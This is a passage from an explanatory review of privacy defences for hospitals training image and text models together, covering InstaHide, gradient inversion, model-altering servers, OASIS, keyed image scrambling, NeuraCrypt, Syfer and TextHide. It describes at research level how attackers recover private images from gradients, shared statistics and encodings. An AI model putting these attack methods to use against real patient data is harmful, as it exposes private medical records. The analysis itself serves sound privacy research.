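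Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the labels but not the normalisation statistics. At batch size 32, this raised Mixup's score from 0.50 to 0.73 and InstaHide's from 0.69 to 0.76, but the score without a defence rose only from 0.45 to 0.48. Errors in the recovered encodings probably carry over into the decoding, a step that isn't necessary for undisguised images. On this evidence, InstaHide alone stops the weaker attacker and lowers accuracy by about 3 points.

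Hospitals can rely on that result only if they keep their normalisation statistics to themselves. Many systems share a running average of them, and Valadi and colleagues showed that a server can work backwards from it. By default, the new average is 90 per cent of the old one plus 10 per cent of the batch's value, so

$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}} .$$

The server knows the old average because it sent that average to the hospital. If it sent 0.50 and receives 0.53, the batch's mean was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.8. The calculation is exact only if the hospital takes a single training step before replying.

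Wan and colleagues proposed a different disguise called Learning to Obscure Data. It replaces each private image with a public one and adjusts the public image's pixels until a trained network represents it much like the private image, while keeping the two far apart in pixel values. On CIFAR-10, this gave 89.5 to 91.8 per cent accuracy and scores of 0.54 to 0.56 against an attack designed for it, clearly better than the 0.39 they measured for InstaHide. However, the method's designers also created the attack, and they offer no theoretical guarantee. The disguised image deliberately keeps the private image's features, so a stronger attacker could use an image generator to search for realistic pictures with the same features.

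### What 934 GPU hours buys

Huang and colleagues estimated that recovering one image from a participant with 5,000 images would take about 934 hours on one GPU if the participant used InstaHide, and a quarter of an hour if it used no defence. They assumed 50 epochs, images of 32 by 32 pixels, and batches of 128 that each take 0.25 hours to invert. The total has four parts:

- **Recovering the encodings:** 5,000 × 50 / 128 is about 1,953 batches, which take 488 hours.
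- **Collecting training data:** another 10,000 encodings for the network that recognises shared images take 20 hours.
- **Training that network:** 10 hours.
- **Matching the encodings:** Carlini and colleagues needed a sixth of an hour for 5,000 encodings. There are now 250,000, or 50 times as many, and the number of pairs grows with the square, so the estimate is 2,500 / 6, or 417 hours.

For a whole collection of 5,000 images, InstaHide multiplies the attacker's work by about 100. The attack has to decode the whole set to get any one image, so its 934 hours recover all 5,000. Inverting one epoch's gradients for 5,000 undisguised images would take about 10 hours. Comparing the 934 hours with a quarter of an hour gives a factor of more than 3,000, which makes InstaHide look stronger than it is.

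An attack could also take less time than the estimate, which covers only one known attack, run as its inventors ran it. The 2021 test decoded images from 20 epochs, and using 20 instead of 50 in the same formula gives 292 hours. For 50,000 images the total rises to 46,579 hours, but almost 90 per cent of that is matching, where attackers could look for shortcuts. For example, two encodings whose labels have no class in common cannot share a private image, so an attacker need not compare them. An attacker can also split the work over many machines. At the rental price that Carlini paid, 934 hours would cost less than $1,600.

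The estimate may be too low in one respect. Huang and colleagues assumed batches of 128 but measured reconstruction quality only for batches of up to 32, and reconstructions get worse as batches grow. They did not show that encodings recovered from batches of 128 are clear enough to match.

By the formula, attacking a hospital's 1,000 images of this size would take 144 hours, or six days, on one GPU, which would deter only casual attackers.

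### What later attacks add

Since 2021, attackers have gained better guesses about what private images look like. Total variation expresses only that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A generative model trained on public pictures has learned much more. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which studies gradient inversion against vision transformers, gives the general form of such an attack. A generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image, and the attacker searches over $z$ instead of the pixels:

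$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; d\big(g(G(z)),\, g^*\big) + R(z) ,$$

where $d$ measures the mismatch between the gradients and $R$ keeps $z$ within the range that the generator handles well. Qian and colleagues used a generator whose $z$ has 64 entries. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, this makes the search space 48 times smaller. They reported that their attack also overcame gradient pruning.

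Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also help attackers. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to offset part of the protection that hospitals get by adding noise to their gradients. *GUIDE* (2025) uses a diffusion model to clean up the output of other inversion attacks. It criticises an earlier diffusion attack for testing only batches of one image, which is unrealistic.

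These gains may not carry over to InstaHide. A generator trained on photographs doesn't produce masked blends, so an attacker would need one that does, or would need to search for the mask as well. Generators could help more with cleaning up images that the attacker has already decoded. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also lists attacks that accumulate leakage over several rounds of training, as an attacker on InstaHide must.

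A learned prior may also make a reconstruction look better without making it more accurate. Valadi and colleagues tested this by starting the search from the true image with varying amounts of noise added. For two networks adapted to CIFAR-10, Swin-T and SwinV2-T, the attack recovered the inputs from any starting point. For three others, the result was only as good as the starting image, which suggests that the gradients added little. An attacker with a good X-ray generator might therefore obtain a convincing chest X-ray that isn't the patient's.

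Small design choices had large effects in these tests. Gradient inversion worked on a ResNet-18 that normalises values before each convolution but not on one that normalises them afterwards. Among five modern networks trained on full-size ImageNet pictures, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch prevented it. However, Valadi and colleagues tested each setting on only one image. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small convolutional networks and low resolutions, which resemble the set-ups they found vulnerable. The reassuring results may therefore not apply to the hospitals.

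### Servers that alter the model

A dishonest server has an easier way to get the images. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method. The server gives every neuron in a fully connected layer the same weights, so they all compute the same quantity, such as average brightness. It also gives each neuron a different threshold, and a neuron responds only to images whose value is above its threshold.

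Suppose the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a batch contains one image with brightness 0.3 and another with 0.5. The neuron with threshold 0.2 responds to both images, and the neuron with threshold 0.4 responds only to the brighter one. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the darker image's contribution, from which the server can recover the image by division. With enough thresholds, most images in a batch fall into an interval of their own.

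If the hospitals use InstaHide, the server gets near-perfect encodings this way, without the errors a search would introduce. It can then run the clustering attack, and the estimate no longer includes the 488 hours of gradient inversion.

Some newer attacks may work less well against a mask. *ARES* (2026) changes the model's weights and biases but not its architecture, and it assumes that the private data is sparse in some form, meaning that a few numbers describe most of it. This is true of photographs, but InstaHide's random sign flips make an image look like noise, which generally isn't sparse. A search found no test of whether InstaHide would stop the attack.

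Hospitals can check the models they receive for signs of an attack. Carletti and colleagues designed tests that look for improbable patterns in a new model's weights. The tests also look for sudden changes from the previous model in the errors and gradients produced on a hospital's own data. They caught all four attacks in all 22 set-ups. With ten participants, the case closest to a group of hospitals, they also raised false alarms in up to 34 per cent of rounds without an attack. With more lenient thresholds, this fell to about 4 per cent, and the tests still missed almost no attacks.

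These attacks were not designed to evade those tests, and attackers can adapt. *MAUI* (2025), for example, requires its server to pass an anomaly detector and uses only the updates to a network's final classification layer. In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) also treat altered models as a response to the limits of passive attacks, which perform poorly when a participant takes several training steps before reporting.

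The attacker could also be one of the hospitals. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025), a participant sends manipulated gradients to infer the other participants' data. Some standard defences, including some meant to protect privacy, increased the leakage in this setting.

### Hiding an image among its own copies

The threshold attack fails if no neuron's gradient, and no difference between two neurons' gradients, isolates a single image. *OASIS* (Jeter, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses data augmentation to prevent that isolation. For each image, a hospital adds transformed copies with the same label to the batch. If an image and a copy always activate the same neurons, the server can recover only the two overlaid, whatever weights it chooses.

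Adding copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees is a suitable defence against the brightness attack because rotation leaves average brightness unchanged. Jeter and colleagues measured the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares pixel errors with the largest possible pixel value. A value above 30 decibels usually means a very good copy. In batches of eight, most reconstructions scored 130 to 145 decibels without the defence, which is essentially perfect, and 15 to 20 with it.

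Rotated copies alone did not stop another attack, in which the server chooses weights so that each neuron tends to respond to only one image. The server still recovered many images perfectly from batches of eight. Adding slanted copies as well lowered the reconstruction scores on ImageNet from above 125 decibels to below 25.

On CIFAR-100, this combination lowered accuracy only from 75.2 to 74.6 per cent. On ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 94.8 to 90.9 per cent, a drop similar to InstaHide's. Rotation alone makes each batch four times as large, so training takes more computation.

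OASIS mixes each image with transformed copies of itself, and the mixing happens in the gradient, so an attacker may be able to unmix them. Jeter and colleagues argue that this would be hard, like sharpening a blurred photograph, because the server doesn't know the exact transformations. But the three rotation angles are public, and InstaHide's history shows that such an argument is weak evidence until someone has made a determined attempt to break the defense. The journal version, *Securing Federated Learning Against Active Reconstruction Attacks* (2026), extends the tests to three text collections.

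Replacing each image with one transformed version, as ordinary augmentation does, offers no protection here. Jeter and colleagues attacked such a defence and recovered the transformed images, which still showed the content of the originals.

### Attacks on the finished model

An attacker who has only the trained classifier can use model inversion. They again use a generator to search for an image, but now they want one that the classifier confidently assigns to a chosen class, rather than one that matches a gradient. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a successful attack produces a recognisable face of someone in the training set.

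Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that the usual test underestimates this leakage. Researchers tend to run one standard attack with fixed settings, even against defences that change the gradients the attack follows. Smith and colleagues kept the generator and the trained classifiers the same, but replaced the attack's loss function with simpler ones and made its steps ten times as large.

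The table shows the percentage of reconstructions in which an independent face classifier recognised the intended person. FaceScrub and CelebA are collections of celebrity photographs, and NegLS and Trap-MID are defences designed specifically against model inversion.

| Training method | FaceScrub, standard attack | FaceScrub, adapted attack | CelebA, standard attack | CelebA, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
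| No defence | 82.3 | 96.9 | 45.9 | 69.5 |
| Mixup | 48.8 | 90.6 | 25.6 | 66.8 |
| NegLS | 10.5 | 69.2 | 34.0 | 35.9 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 | 9.2 | 30.2 |

Mixup appeared to reduce leakage on FaceScrub by 33.5 points under the standard attack, but the reduction was only 6.3 points under the adapted attack. On CelebA, the reduction shrank from 20.3 points to 2.7. Most of Mixup's apparent protection therefore came from the standard attack's failure. NegLS lost most of its apparent protection on FaceScrub but kept it on CelebA.

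The rates also depend on the judge. One model's developers had trained it to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. For that model, the usual judge recognised 43 per cent of the faces, while a judge also trained to resist such examples recognised 90 per cent of the same faces.

This kind of robustness predicted leakage fairly well across defences. Smith and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier relies on features people can see, such as the shape of a nose, and that a generator can turn these back into a face. A less robust classifier relies more on patterns that help it classify but that people can't recognise. A defence that reduces leakage may therefore make the classifier easier to fool.

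The attack was tested on ordinary Mixup, not InstaHide. InstaHide's mask might not hinder it much, because networks trained with InstaHide on CIFAR-10 classify plain images almost as well as encoded ones. An attacker could then run the search on plain images and ignore the encoding.

These percentages overstate the danger for the hospitals' pneumonia classifier because its "pneumonia" class covers many patients. The same search would tend to produce a typical diseased lung rather than any one person's X-ray. A network trained to recognise individual patients would be much closer to the face-recognition case.

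## Does scrambling under a secret key work better than mixing?

In *Conformal Prediction for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Balinsky, Krzemiński and Balinsky (2025) trained a small neural network on three versions of the MNIST digits. On plain images, the network classified 98.11 per cent of the test digits correctly. When they encrypted every image with AES, a standard cipher, under one fixed key, accuracy fell to 36.88 per cent. When they gave each image its own key, it fell to 9.56 per cent, no better than guessing among ten digits.

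The middle result is surprising because properly encrypted data should look random. The probable cause is how Balinsky and colleagues used the cipher. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and in the mode they chose, each 16-byte piece also depends on the pieces before it. The chain begins with a starting value that should be new for every message, but they kept it fixed so that identical inputs would give identical outputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, or 49 pieces, and the first few are usually blank. If two images agree in their first eight pieces, so do their encrypted versions, and everything after the first difference looks random. Both the network and an attacker can therefore detect roughly how far down the first stroke begins, which is a weak clue to the digit.

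Methods designed for learning leave many more clues than this. With one fixed key, they can lose almost no accuracy, less than InstaHide lost, but an attacker then has many encodings made in the same way. Changing the key for every image reduced accuracy by 2 to 47 points in published tests. Encoding chest X-rays with a secret neural network preserved accuracy, but attackers who had the original X-rays matched every one to its encoding. Keyed scrambling can therefore be more accurate than mixing, but the evidence that it is more secure is weak.

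### Why a vision transformer can absorb a fixed key

Learnable encryption usually means rearranging an image under a secret key. Aso, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *Disposable-key-based image encryption for collaborative learning of Vision Transformer*, give a typical procedure for an image of 224 by 224 pixels:

1. Cut the image into 196 square blocks of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Use the key to generate a random order, and rearrange the blocks in that order.
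3. List the 768 colour values in each block (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), and rearrange them in a second random order.
4. Reassemble the blocks into an image and train on it.

A vision transformer is a good match for this procedure because it also begins by cutting the image into blocks. It lists the values of block $i$ as a row $x_i$, multiplies the row by a matrix of weights $E$, and adds a list of numbers $p_i$ that marks the block's position:

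$$z_i = x_i E + p_i .$$

If the key rearranges the values in every block by the same permutation matrix $P$, the network receives $x_iP$. Changing the weights to $P^{-1}E$ cancels the rearrangement, because $x_iPP^{-1}E = x_iE$. For example, a block of three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and weights 1, 2 and 3 gives a weighted sum of 3.5. If the key reorders the pixels to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the weights 3, 1 and 2 give the same sum. The network can compensate for a rearrangement of the blocks by moving each $p_i$ along with its block. The later layers need no change because they treat the blocks as an unordered set.

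*Combined Use of Federated Learning and Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification* (Nagamori and Kiya, 2023) applied this algebra to federated learning. Ten participants trained a vision transformer together, then used a key to rearrange its first-layer weights and position markers and encoded their test images to match. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.7 per cent, compared with 97.8 per cent for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, it was 85.1 per cent in both cases.

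However, the participants trained on plain images. The encoding hides only the images they later send to the finished model, so it does not prevent gradient inversion during training. The same algebra also makes the key recoverable. Every participant has seen the model before its weights were rearranged, and anyone who also sees the rearranged version can work out the key by comparing the two, just as one could match the weights 3, 1 and 2 to 1, 2 and 3. The key therefore protects test images only from someone who never had the original model.

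### What fresh keys cost

Aso and colleagues encoded the training images themselves. Their five clients sent encoded images to a central server, which did all the training, so this is not federated learning. When all the clients shared one key, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by almost 10 points, although mathematically a fixed key need not reduce accuracy. Accuracy probably fell because they started with a network already trained on plain images and did not rearrange its weights to match the key, so the network had to learn the new order from the encoded images.

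Giving every image its own keys lowered accuracy by another 5 points. Almost all of the loss came from moving pixels. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 91.4 per cent when only the blocks moved, 82.5 when only the pixels moved and 82.7 when both did. No single set of weights can undo a different pixel order in every image, so the network has to rely on features that don't depend on the order, such as how bright a block is.

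These figures may overstate the proposed system's accuracy. The experiment used new keys for each image in each of 20 epochs, but clients in the system send their encoded images only once. They would have to send 20 encodings of every image to reproduce the experiment. As with InstaHide, a single encoding per image would probably give lower accuracy.

*Learnable Image Encryption Without Key Management for Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer* (Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya, 2025) tests a compromise in which all clients share the key that rearranges the blocks, but each client generates new pixel keys for every image and never needs to store them. The network's position markers move to match the rearranged blocks. Pixels move only within small sub-blocks, which preserves more structure. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, but the gap from plain training was wider on 30 classes of larger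 photographs from Tiny ImageNet.

Hao, He and colleagues went further in *Human-Imperceptible, Machine-Recognizable Images* (IJCAI 2025) and removed the position markers. Without them, a transformer gives the same answer for any order of the blocks, so each image can have a new random order that nobody needs to know. Their second encoding cuts each block into quarters and averages them into one. This keeps the blocks in place but discards three quarters of the numbers.

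| Encoding | Data | Accuracy on plain images, % | Accuracy on encoded images, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aso and colleagues, one key for all images | CIFAR-10 | 97.7 | 88.1 |
| Aso and colleagues, new keys for every image | CIFAR-10 | 97.7 | 82.7 |
| Hirose and colleagues, shared block key, new pixel keys | CIFAR-10 | – | over 90 |
| Hao and colleagues, shuffled blocks | ImageNet | 81.8 | 79.7 |
| Hao and colleagues, averaged quarters | ImageNet | 81.8 | 78.0 |
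| Hao and colleagues, both | ImageNet | 81.8 | 69.5 |

Shuffling blocks lowers accuracy on ImageNet by 2 points, less than half the drop with InstaHide. Hao and colleagues got that result by replacing the position markers with a component that depends only on a block's content. Without that component, accuracy fell by 3 points. But each block of 16 by 16 pixels is still an intact piece of the original image, and accuracy fell by 12 points when they combined both encodings to hide more.

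### What scrambling leaves behind

A large number of possible keys is weak evidence that a scrambling method is secure, because an attacker doesn't have to try them all. Defenders of these methods often point out that 196 blocks can be arranged in about $10^{365}$ orders, far more than anyone could try. But letter-substitution puzzles in newspapers have $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys, and people solve them with a pencil because some letters are more common than others.

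Images have similar regularities. Neighbouring blocks usually match along their edges, so an attacker can reassemble them like a jigsaw puzzle. Hao and colleagues argue that solving such puzzles is NP-hard, but as with InstaHide, worst-case hardness doesn't protect photographs. They tested a solver from 2015 that uses only the two rows of pixels nearest each edge. Smaller blocks, gaps between blocks and missing blocks all made its reconstructions worse. Halving the block size lowered accuracy from 78.7 to 73.3 per cent, while dropping a tenth of the blocks lowered it to 77.1. A solver with a trained model of what photographs look like would be a harder test.

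They also trained a transformer to undo the averaging of quarters. It returned images in a different style, with faces and text too blurred to identify. That is some evidence of protection, though only against the small model they trained.

Rearranging the pixels inside a block hides its details but doesn't change its average brightness. Anyone who can put the blocks back in order can therefore average each one to get a small greyscale version of the image. In the scheme by Hirose and colleagues, all clients have the key for the block order. The cloud server, which the scheme treats as untrusted, may be able to work out the order too. It receives a copy of a publicly available transformer whose position markers have been rearranged with the key, and it can compare them with the public originals.

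With sub-blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, averaging would give a picture of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 images have only 32 by 32 pixels before the network enlarges them, so the attacker would see nearly the whole picture in greyscale. An X-ray would show the outline of the chest but little detail. That might still be enough to match the encoding to a scan the attacker already had. Hirose and colleagues found that smaller sub-blocks gave better accuracy, but they also give this attacker a sharper picture.

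Their security tests didn't cover this route. They ran a jigsaw attack on images whose blocks were already in order and found that its output looked no more like the originals than the scrambled images did. A jigsaw solver moves pieces without averaging them, so its failure doesn't show that the images are safe.

Aso and colleagues report that the first two learnable encryption methods, from 2018 and 2019, were not robust even against attackers who had only the encoded images. Researchers responded by adding block scrambling and more keys, but others then developed jigsaw attacks on the scrambled blocks.

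Most of the security claims also assume that attackers have only encoded images. With a fixed key, one original and its encoding would usually be enough to break the pixel scrambling. The attacker can match blocks by their values, which rearranging doesn't change, and then see where each value went. A patient with a copy of their own X-ray could do this if they could find its encoding. Fresh keys prevent the attack from extending to other images, which is the main reason to use them despite their drawbacks.

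### Scrambling images and gradients together

*Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning via Dual Obfuscation* (Itabashi, Sawada and colleagues, August 2026) combined image scrambling with random changes to the gradients. Each of five participants scrambled its images under new keys in every epoch and set a random share of its gradient entries to zero before sending them. The server averaged the non-zero entries it received for each weight.

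They tested this against APRIL, an attack specific to vision transformers that calculates the input instead of searching for it as ordinary gradient inversion does. The gradients of the position markers and the first attention layer form equations that an attacker can solve for the layer's input, as Sawada, Imaizumi and Kiya (2024) explain in *Enhancing Security Using Random Binary Weights in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*. Undoing the first matrix multiplication then gives the image.

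The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The columns give the share of blocks that each scrambling step affected.

| Gradient entries set to zero | No scrambling | Half the blocks | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.44 | 88.84 | 51.36 |
| 20% | 98.38 | 89.47 | 52.45 |
| 50% | 98.37 | 89.49 | 52.37 |
| 80% | 98.32 | 88.63 | 50.50 |

Setting entries to zero barely reduced accuracy, while scrambling all the blocks reduced it by 47 points and scrambling half of them by about 10. But when Itabashi and colleagues left the gradients almost intact, the APRIL attack recovered regions that looked like the original. Only full scrambling kept the content hidden in that test.

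It is not clear that the scrambling's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Sawada and colleagues had already found that zeroing 20 per cent of the entries defeated APRIL without scrambling. Itabashi and colleagues had to reduce the zeroed share to between one entry in 10,000 and one in 100,000 before scrambling made a visible difference.

However, APRIL is a poor test of random zeros because it needs exact equations. An attacker who instead searches for an image with matching gradients can leave the zeroed entries out of the comparison. Huang and colleagues found images still recognisable after 90 per cent pruning, though pruning removes the smallest entries rather than random ones. Scrambling could matter more against this kind of search. Itabashi and colleagues leave attacks that adapt to the defence for future work.

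The loss of 47 points may also overstate how much full scrambling reduces accuracy. It was measured after only ten epochs of training, with a new block order and new pixel orders for every image. Aso and colleagues scrambled images the same way, but trained a larger transformer for 20 epochs and lost 15 points.

### Tasks other than classification

Almost every accuracy figure for these methods comes from classification, which is unusually tolerant of damage to its inputs. *Beyond Classification* (Ranke, Hübner and colleagues, August 2026) trained networks from scratch on photographs of 15 kinds of animal. Accuracy was 87 per cent on plain images and still 57 per cent on images blurred so heavily that little but patches of colour could remain. Guessing would give 6.7 per cent.

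They then tried two tasks that depend on layout. In one, a network receives two rotated copies of the same image and estimates the angle between them. Its average error was 2.5 degrees on plain images, compared with 90 for random guessing. Rotating and flipping blocks or changing their colours had little effect. Moving small blocks around the image increased the error much more than moving large ones, because large blocks preserve more of the overall layout. A learnable encryption scheme that moves both blocks and pixels substantially increased the error at every block size, even though classification accuracy remained well above chance.

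The other task was a jigsaw puzzle, in which a network had to return shuffled pieces to their places. Networks did surprisingly well on some scrambled images, but when Ranke and colleagues tested the same networks on images scrambled under a different key, performance dropped sharply towards chance. The networks had learned traces that the fixed key left at particular positions, rather than how parts of a photograph fit together. Ranke and colleagues point out that good performance on this task can be a sign of leakage, since an attacker also wants to put the pieces back.

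They ran each configuration only once and did not test whether the two tasks predict performance on practical tasks such as outlining a tumour. The results also depend on the type of scrambling. When Hao and colleagues averaged the quarters of each block but left the blocks in place, their largest model's standard score for finding objects in photographs fell from 42.0 to 39.5. A hospital that wants to locate a fracture as well as detect it would need an encoding that preserves positions, but an attacker could then also learn where things are.

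### A secret neural network as the key

A network can easily adapt to permutations because they are linear. *NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more complicated disguise for hospitals that want to publish X-rays for anyone to train on. Each hospital creates a neural network with random weights, keeps it secret and never trains it. The hospital passes every X-ray through this network and publishes the outputs with their undisguised labels.

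The encoder cuts an X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 blocks and passes each one through several random layers. Between layers it replaces negative values with zero, which makes the encoding nonlinear. It then adds a list of random numbers that depends on the block's position, applies a final layer and shuffles the blocks into a new order for every image. Each encoded block has 2,048 numbers, so the encoding is much larger than the X-ray.

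Yala and colleagues tested this on two X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with five diagnoses including a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Plain X-rays | NeuraCrypt |
|---|---|---|
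| MIMIC-CXR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CheXpert | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Both, with one encoder | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Both, with a separate secret encoder each | – | 0.82 |

The encoding did not measurably reduce accuracy, and two hospitals with different secret encoders gained 2 to 3 points by combining their data. This works because the classifier learns from the labels which encodings from the two hospitals should lead to the same answer. The comparison used a small one-layer transformer for both plain and encoded X-rays, so it doesn't show that NeuraCrypt would match the best available X-ray classifier.

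The argument for privacy started from an ideal encoder, which would map every X-ray to a random X-ray with the same label. A pneumonia X-ray could become any other pneumonia X-ray, and the encodings would reveal nothing except the labels. Yala and colleagues acknowledged that this guarantee doesn't extend to random neural networks, which they hoped would approximate the ideal. *PEOPL* (Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues, 2023) later developed the theoretical case for such encoders.

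The practical evidence was again that particular attacks had failed. One attack tried to train a copy of the secret encoder from X-rays and encodings without knowing which belonged together. The copy's error was 0.43 times that of always predicting the average encoding when the target was a simple linear encoder, but more than four times that baseline when the target was NeuraCrypt. Yala and colleagues warned that better attacks might succeed, and published a challenge.

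### How attackers matched every X-ray

Two months later, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, solved the first part of the challenge, in which the attacker receives a set of X-rays and their encodings in random order and must match them. They matched all 14,643 X-rays correctly in under six hours on one machine, and did equally well on 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

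The attack turns a weak clue into a complete match:

1. Attackers can create random encoders of their own, so they can produce any number of blocks with known encodings. Carlini and colleagues trained a network on these to judge whether a block and an encoding belong together, using simple statistics such as the mean and the spread of the values. It was right up to 80 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50.
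2. They combined the judgments for all 256 blocks into a score for each X-ray and encoding, which was more than 95 per cent accurate. As with InstaHide, false matches still far outnumbered true ones, and the best overall matching was right for only a few per cent of the images.
3. The position numbers gave away the shuffling. Two encoded blocks from the same position tend to resemble each other, because the encoder added the same numbers to both. This allowed the attackers to put the blocks of all the encodings in a common order.
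4. With the blocks in order, they could compare images position by position, which improved the matching. They repeated the last two steps until every match was correct.

They could also train a copy of the secret encoder on the matched pairs. Each pair supplies about half a million numbers and the encoder has roughly 30 million weights, so by their count 60 pairs are enough to determine it.

Yala and colleagues replied that the attack "does not reflect a real-world scenario", because someone who already has all the original X-rays has no reason to attack. The second part of the challenge gives the attacker only the encodings and other X-rays of the same kind, and was still unsolved in 2021. Carlini and colleagues agreed that their attack could not work from encodings alone. But they argued that cryptographers have long considered security against only such limited attackers inadequate, that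 any patient can obtain their own scan, and that a hospital cannot take back published data if someone finds a better attack ten years later.

The severity of the break depends on how many original X-rays a real attacker would have. Yala and colleagues assumed that anyone who learned the encoder could easily recover the X-rays. If 60 matched pairs are enough to learn it, an attacker with a small part of a hospital's data could expose the rest. But Carlini and colleagues matched complete sets, and did not test an attacker who had only 60 originals and had to find their encodings among thousands. The attack therefore shows conclusively that NeuraCrypt fails the distinguishing standard, but it is weaker evidence that strangers could reconstruct its X-rays.

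They also proved that the ideal encoder is unattainable. If a hospital had one, the encodings of a single pneumonia X-ray under random keys would look exactly like those of all pneumonia X-rays. The hospital could then encode one pneumonia X-ray and one healthy X-ray thousands of times and train an accurate classifier on the results. Building the ideal encoder is therefore at least as hard as learning to diagnose pneumonia from two examples, which would remove the hospital's need for anyone else's data.

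### Training the disguise against an attacker

In response, Yala, Quach and colleagues (2022) designed *Syfer* to resist the matching attack. Syfer alternates random layers, which are again the hospital's secret key, with layers trained on public X-rays. During training, one network learns to match X-rays to their encodings, while the trained layers are adjusted to make it fail. Other networks, each with a fixed key, learn to reconstruct the X-rays, and the trained layers are also adjusted to let them succeed, so that the encoding doesn't simply destroy the information. The hospital also shuffles the class names so that outsiders don't know which label means "pneumonia".

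Syfer's privacy measure is "guesswork". The attacker has all the originals and encodings, ranks every possible pair from most to least likely, and tries them in order until one is correct. With $n$ images there are $n^2$ pairs, of which $n$ are correct, so blind guessing takes

$$\frac{n^2+1}{n+1}$$

attempts on average. For 10,000 images this is 9,999. The table gives the results on MIMIC-CXR, which Syfer's designers did not use to train its layers.

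| Encoding | Average guesses needed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None, same classifier as Syfer | – | 0.84 |
| None, best classifier | – | 0.86 |
| InstaHide | 1 | – |
| DP-Image, which adds random noise | 1,379 | 0.53 |
| Syfer | 8,411 | 0.78 |

An attacker who had the original images could match an InstaHide encoding to its original on the first guess. Against Syfer, the attacker did little better than guessing blindly, but the classifier's AUC was 6 points lower than on plain X-rays. DP-Image gave less protection than Syfer and left the classifier barely better than chance.

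The figure of 8,411 guesses is an estimate for one kind of attacker, not a guarantee. Yala and colleagues define guesswork for an attacker with unlimited computing power, but they measured it with neural networks they trained themselves. A better attacker would need fewer guesses, so the true value can only be lower. NeuraCrypt had also resisted its designers' attacks.

Syfer also assumes that attackers cannot get images they choose encoded with the hospital's key, although a patient who goes in for a scan comes close to doing so. Shuffling the class names hides the diagnosis only if the classes are about equally large. If one X-ray in ten shows pneumonia, an attacker can easily tell that the smaller class is pneumonia.

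## Does mixing protect text and language models?

Hospitals might also want to train a language model together on their written radiology reports. Mixing has only partly protected text. Attackers recovered most of the sentence vectors that TextHide, InstaHide's counterpart for text, had disguised. Two methods from 2026 mix the internal vectors of larger language models. One resisted its designers' attacks well, but those attacks were fairly weak. With the other, attackers could recover almost no documents exactly, but they could still recover most of the words.

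### Why words cannot be averaged

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. These numbers are only labels, so averaging two of them does not blend their meanings. If "fracture" is token 4,000 and "normal" is token 6,000, their average is token 5,000, which could be an unrelated word such as "banana". *LINDA* (2021) points out that sentences also differ in length, and that it is unclear what it means to blend a word with the padding that fills out a shorter sentence.

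The vectors that a model computes from text can be averaged. *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification* (2019) blended sentences either word by word, using each word's embedding (the vector that represents it), or as a whole, using one vector per sentence. *MixText* (2020) blended the output of a chosen layer inside the model. Both papers used blending to try to improve classifiers, not to hide text.

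The fixed vocabulary also helps attackers. An attacker who recovers a slightly wrong embedding can replace it with the nearest one in the vocabulary and often get the exact word, whereas a slightly wrong pixel value stays wrong.

### TextHide

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *TextHide*, adapted InstaHide to federated learning on text. Each participant does the following:

1. It runs each sentence through BERT, a pretrained language model, and keeps one vector of 768 numbers.
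2. It blends this vector with those of $k-1$ other sentences, using random mixing weights.
3. It picks a sign mask from a secret pool of $m$ masks and applies it to the blend.
4. It averages the labels with the same weights.
5. It trains a small classifier on the results and sends the server the gradients for both the classifier and BERT.

A second version takes about half of the $k$ sentences from a public collection.

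InstaHide draws a new mask every time, whereas TextHide reuses masks from a limited pool because a larger one made learning harder. For most tasks, Huang and colleagues used 256 masks and $k = 4$. With 256 masks, the chance that a sentence gets the same mask more than once is 16 per cent over 10 epochs and 83 per cent over 30 epochs, the most they tried, although they argued that this would almost never happen.

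On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, TextHide lowered scores by 1.9 points on average, and mixing in public text lowered them by another 2.5. At a fixed $m$, changing $k$ made little difference. The loss was larger on small datasets. On 67,000 examples of positive and negative film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4 to 91.7 per cent, or 91.3 with public text. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with only 2,500 examples, it fell from 72.0 to 65.2, or 54.4 with public text, which is not far above guessing. Training on RTE is unstable even without TextHide, but a single hospital's dataset could be just as small.

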